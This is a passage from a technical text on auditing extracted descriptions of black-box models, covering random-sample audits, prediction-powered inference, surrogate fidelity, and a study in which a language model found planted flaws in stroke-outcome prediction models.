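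The analyst can test an extracted rule by querying the target with inputs that meet the rule's conditions but break its conclusion. A single acceptance refutes the rule. For example, sentences about male fashion designers born outside the Americas would test one of the doubtful rules that Blum and colleagues extracted from BERT-large. The analyst can also query the target during the run, as da Silva and Yovine did to check assumed answers.

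Checking the evidence cannot reveal states that the learner never discovered. Suppose the target accepts strings with an even number of a's unless they begin with bbb, and the simulator ignores the exception. All five entries in the table are correct, but the automaton is wrong about every string that begins with bbb and has an even number of a's, which is about 6% of long random strings.

### Auditing a fresh sample

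Random testing against the target can find such errors. If the description and the target agree on 300 fresh inputs, the error rate on that distribution is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for equivalence queries. One disagreement raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. This test measures P(h ≠ t) directly, so it needs no estimate of the simulator's accuracy.

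As with equivalence queries, every audit needs new inputs, and repeated audits need larger and larger samples.

The audit covers only the distribution the sample comes from. On ten-letter strings with 0.5% a's, a sample of 300 would contain no disagreement between the target and the student's automaton about 72% of the time. The automaton would then pass the audit, although it is wrong on about half of uniformly drawn strings.

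An audit can also go out of date. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) discusses surrogates for scientific experiments, whose predictions researchers sometimes report as measurements. It describes trust in a surrogate as a "measured, perishable relationship" between a model, a task and a deployment. Audits that imitate the deployment establish this trust, and retraining or a change in the inputs ends it. In extraction, changes to the target matter as well as changes to the simulator. If a provider updates the model behind a public interface, an audit of the old version does not cover the new one.

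### Correcting a simulated average

Sometimes the analyst only needs a number, such as the share of inputs that the target accepts. A simulator can label 100,000 inputs without querying the target, but any bias in its answers carries over to the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* how to remove this bias with a small sample of the target's answers.

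Write f(x) for the simulator's answer to input x and y for the target's, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The corrected estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The first average covers N inputs that only the simulator has labelled. The second covers n inputs that both have labelled, and it is the average difference between the real and the simulated answer. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

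1.96 √(v_d/n + v_f/N),

where v_d is the variance of the differences yᵢ − f(xᵢ) and v_f is the variance of the simulator's answers.

For ten-letter strings with 5% a's, N = 100,000 and n = 500, the student accepts about 59.9% of the strings. On the smaller sample, the target's acceptance rate should be about 7.6 percentage points higher than the student's, and adding this difference gives the target's correct rate, about 67.4%. The interval is ±2.3 points, compared with ±4.1 points from the 500 real answers alone. Reaching ±2.3 with only real answers would take about 1,540 of them, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the effective sample size.

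*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of real answers required falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the simulated and real answers. Here R² is 0.72, which suggests a saving of 72%, and the formula above achieves 68%. On uniform strings, the student rejects almost everything and its answers are almost uncorrelated with the target's. The correction still gives the right average, about 50%, but the interval is no narrower than with real answers alone.

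A poor simulator can even make the interval wider than it would be with real answers alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, examine a later version of the method that guards against this by giving simulated answers less weight when they correlate weakly with the real ones. In very large samples, this version is never less precise than using real answers alone, but in small samples it can be, because it has to estimate the weight from the same scarce data. For normally distributed data, it improves precision only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real answers. With 20 real answers, the threshold is about 0.24. Mani and colleagues also show that using the same real answers to choose the weight and compute the estimate can make the interval too narrow, and they recommend splitting the sample.

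The method assumes that both samples come from the same distribution and that the simulator did not train on the n real answers. If the simulator did train on them, the differences will look smaller than they are elsewhere.

The interval also relies on a normal approximation, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* notes is less accurate for small samples. The paper suggests bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Neither method works if all the real answers match the simulated ones, because the estimated variance of the differences is then zero and resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros. With 300 matching answers, the interval would allow for no simulator error, although an error rate of up to about 1% is still plausible. The audit bound is safer to report in that case.

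The correction changes the average but not the individual answers, so it cannot fix a wrong table entry or transition. It also doesn't help measure the fidelity of a description that matches the simulator perfectly. The simulated disagreement is then zero on every input, so the corrected estimate is the share of real answers that differ from the description, which is the same number an ordinary audit gives.

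### Agreement on answers and on changes to the input

Two models can agree on ordinary inputs and still respond differently when part of an input changes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this for eleven language models to find out when studying an open model can explain a closed one. In one test, the models answered yes/no questions about short passages. The researchers recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", and how much that preference changed when they removed a sentence or a word.

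For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation between their preferences was 0.72. The squared correlation between the changes in those preferences was 0.45 when the researchers removed sentences and 0.17 when they removed single words. Some of this gap comes from pooling all the questions, because shared accuracy inflates agreement here as it does between students and their teachers. The figures for preferences and sentence removals were much closer among questions whose correct answer was "yes" (0.50 and 0.43) and among those whose correct answer was "no" (0.41 and 0.43).

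Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a stand-in on the kind of claim it will support. For automata, these claims concern small changes to strings, since L* finds states by adding letters and comparing the answers. An audit should therefore include pairs of strings that differ by a letter or two, and compare how often the answer changes in the target and in the stand-in.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

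All these checks assume that someone can learn enough about a model by querying it. Liu and Yang tested this assumption in November 2026 on models whose faults they knew in advance (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*).

They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. From 25 facts recorded at enrolment, they trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models, which gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. The flaws were of three kinds:

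- **Under-predicted subgroup.** The copy gives too low a risk to patients with a certain combination of features. Liu and Yang subtracted 1 from the log-odds, which turns a 20% risk into about 8%.
- **Reversed risk factor.** A factor known to raise the risk, such as unconsciousness, lowers it instead.
- **Implausible step.** The risk jumps at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

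The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could run calculations and query the model for predictions, but it could not see the model's parameters, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It had to write a formula that reproduced the model's predictions, list the model's problems, and list any relationships a doctor would not expect. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

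GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), and in 68 of those 69 it put the flaw first in its list of problems. All three failures were on the model with the weakest reversed effect. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so there are effectively 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws, also through queries alone. They wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. The study therefore does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it.

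The formulas reproduced the models closely. The table shows R² on patients enrolled after the training period. Here, R² is the share of the variation in a model's log-odds that the formula accounts for. The analyst's formula was a conventional statistical fit.

| Audited models | GPT-6 Astra's formula | Analyst's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machines | 0.990 | 0.973 |
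| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural networks | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

GPT-6 Astra's formulas were more accurate than the analyst's but also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42, which made them harder to read. For the two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang repeated the audit with access to the networks' weights. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone, so access to the internals added very little, at least for small networks like these.

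A formula can score well overall and still miss a flaw in the model. In one model built from gradient-boosted trees, the reversed effect of unconsciousness changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. Leaving it out of a formula would raise the average error over all patients by only about 0.04, and GPT-6 Astra's formulas for the tree models already had an average error of 0.14. Yet all three runs found this flaw, probably because the auditor could choose its own inputs and compare patients who differed only in consciousness.

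The audit also produced many doubtful reports. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had specified in advance. Most of these described real features that were too small to pass or that affected only some patients, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on clean models, the audit reported at least one problem. Each report is a claim about the model's predictions, so further queries can test it without patient data.

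The same design could test an extraction that relies on a simulator. The analyst makes a known change to the target, such as making it reject every string that begins with bbb, and then repeats the whole procedure, including any training of the simulator. If the new automaton lacks the change, the procedure does not track the target closely enough to reveal that kind of fault. A change that breaks prefix closure would expose a filter that assumes prefix closure if the new automaton did not show the change.

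### Fidelity to the model and truth about the task

A faithful description reproduces the model's errors, so it can still be wrong about the world. Liu and Yang measured this gap too. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, and only 11% of them held in patients enrolled later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. Much of what the models had learned beyond the established risk factors was noise. After Liu and Yang removed relationships that did not hold in the training data, 33% of the rest held in later patients, about the same as the 30% for candidates from an ordinary regression analysis.

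The opposite can also happen: most of the automata that Zuurmond extracted were truer to the task than to the network.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, criticises treating fidelity as a sign that an explanation has captured what matters. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula reproduced the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, the formula 0.67, and a linear formula fitted directly to the costs 0.78. The formula fitted to the network left out, among other things, the nonlinear pattern that made the network better than a linear model.

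Part of the gap between the scores of 0.78 and 0.67 may come from the way Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models. If both formulas were the best linear fits on the same data, the gap could come only from a linear pattern in the network's errors. Correcting that pattern would raise the network's own score from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems too high to be realistic. This uncertainty does not affect the main point, because no linear formula could score much better than 0.78 on these data, however faithful it was to the network.

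In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income range and again fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula's fidelity was about 0.65 both in this range and among the highest incomes, which were left out of training. The network predicted prices better than the formula in the middle range but worse among the highest incomes, where its typical error was 0.93 and the formula's was 0.84. Fidelity therefore did not reveal that the network was less accurate outside its training range.

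For yes/no classifications, the inequality extends to the task. If y is the correct answer, then

P(h ≠ y) ≤ P(h ≠ s) + P(s ≠ t) + P(t ≠ y).

Real calls to the target can measure the second term, but only labelled data about the world can measure the third. Which terms matter depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a hospital's model can ignore the third term, because they want to know what the model does, including its mistakes, but someone who hopes to learn about strokes from it needs the third term too.

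### When a simplified description is enough

One could reply that nobody expects a simplified description to be exact, and that it is useful because it leaves things out. Ozaki and colleagues make a similar case for using decision trees to approximate part of a model rather than the whole. A tree for the pronouns that BERT chooses in one type of sentence doesn't describe the rest of the language model, but extracting a description of the whole could be infeasible.

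Imperfect descriptions can also be useful in practice. Liu and colleagues, who explained GPT-4o through smaller models, used the explanations to decide which examples to remove from long prompts. They removed as many as they could while keeping GPT-4o's performance at 90% or more of its original level. With explanations from the smaller models, they achieved on average 91.7% of the reduction they achieved with GPT-4o's own explanations. Because they tested the shortened prompts on GPT-4o itself, errors in the explanations made the reduction somewhat smaller but could not go unnoticed.

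An analyst may be able to tell in advance where a stand-in is reliable. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of cases where a single sentence gave Qwen's own answer the strongest support, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In the other cases, it was right 47% of the time. An analyst could use the stand-in for the first group and query the target for the rest.

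The reply succeeds if the description comes with its domain and its measured error. For example, a report might state that an automaton disagrees with a particular version of the target on at most 1% of ten-letter strings with 0.5% a's, with 95% confidence, based on 300 real calls. That could truthfully be said of the automaton that accepts only strings without a's, since its true error on such strings is 0.1%. Readers whose strings are longer or contain more a's would then know that the error figure does not apply to their strings.
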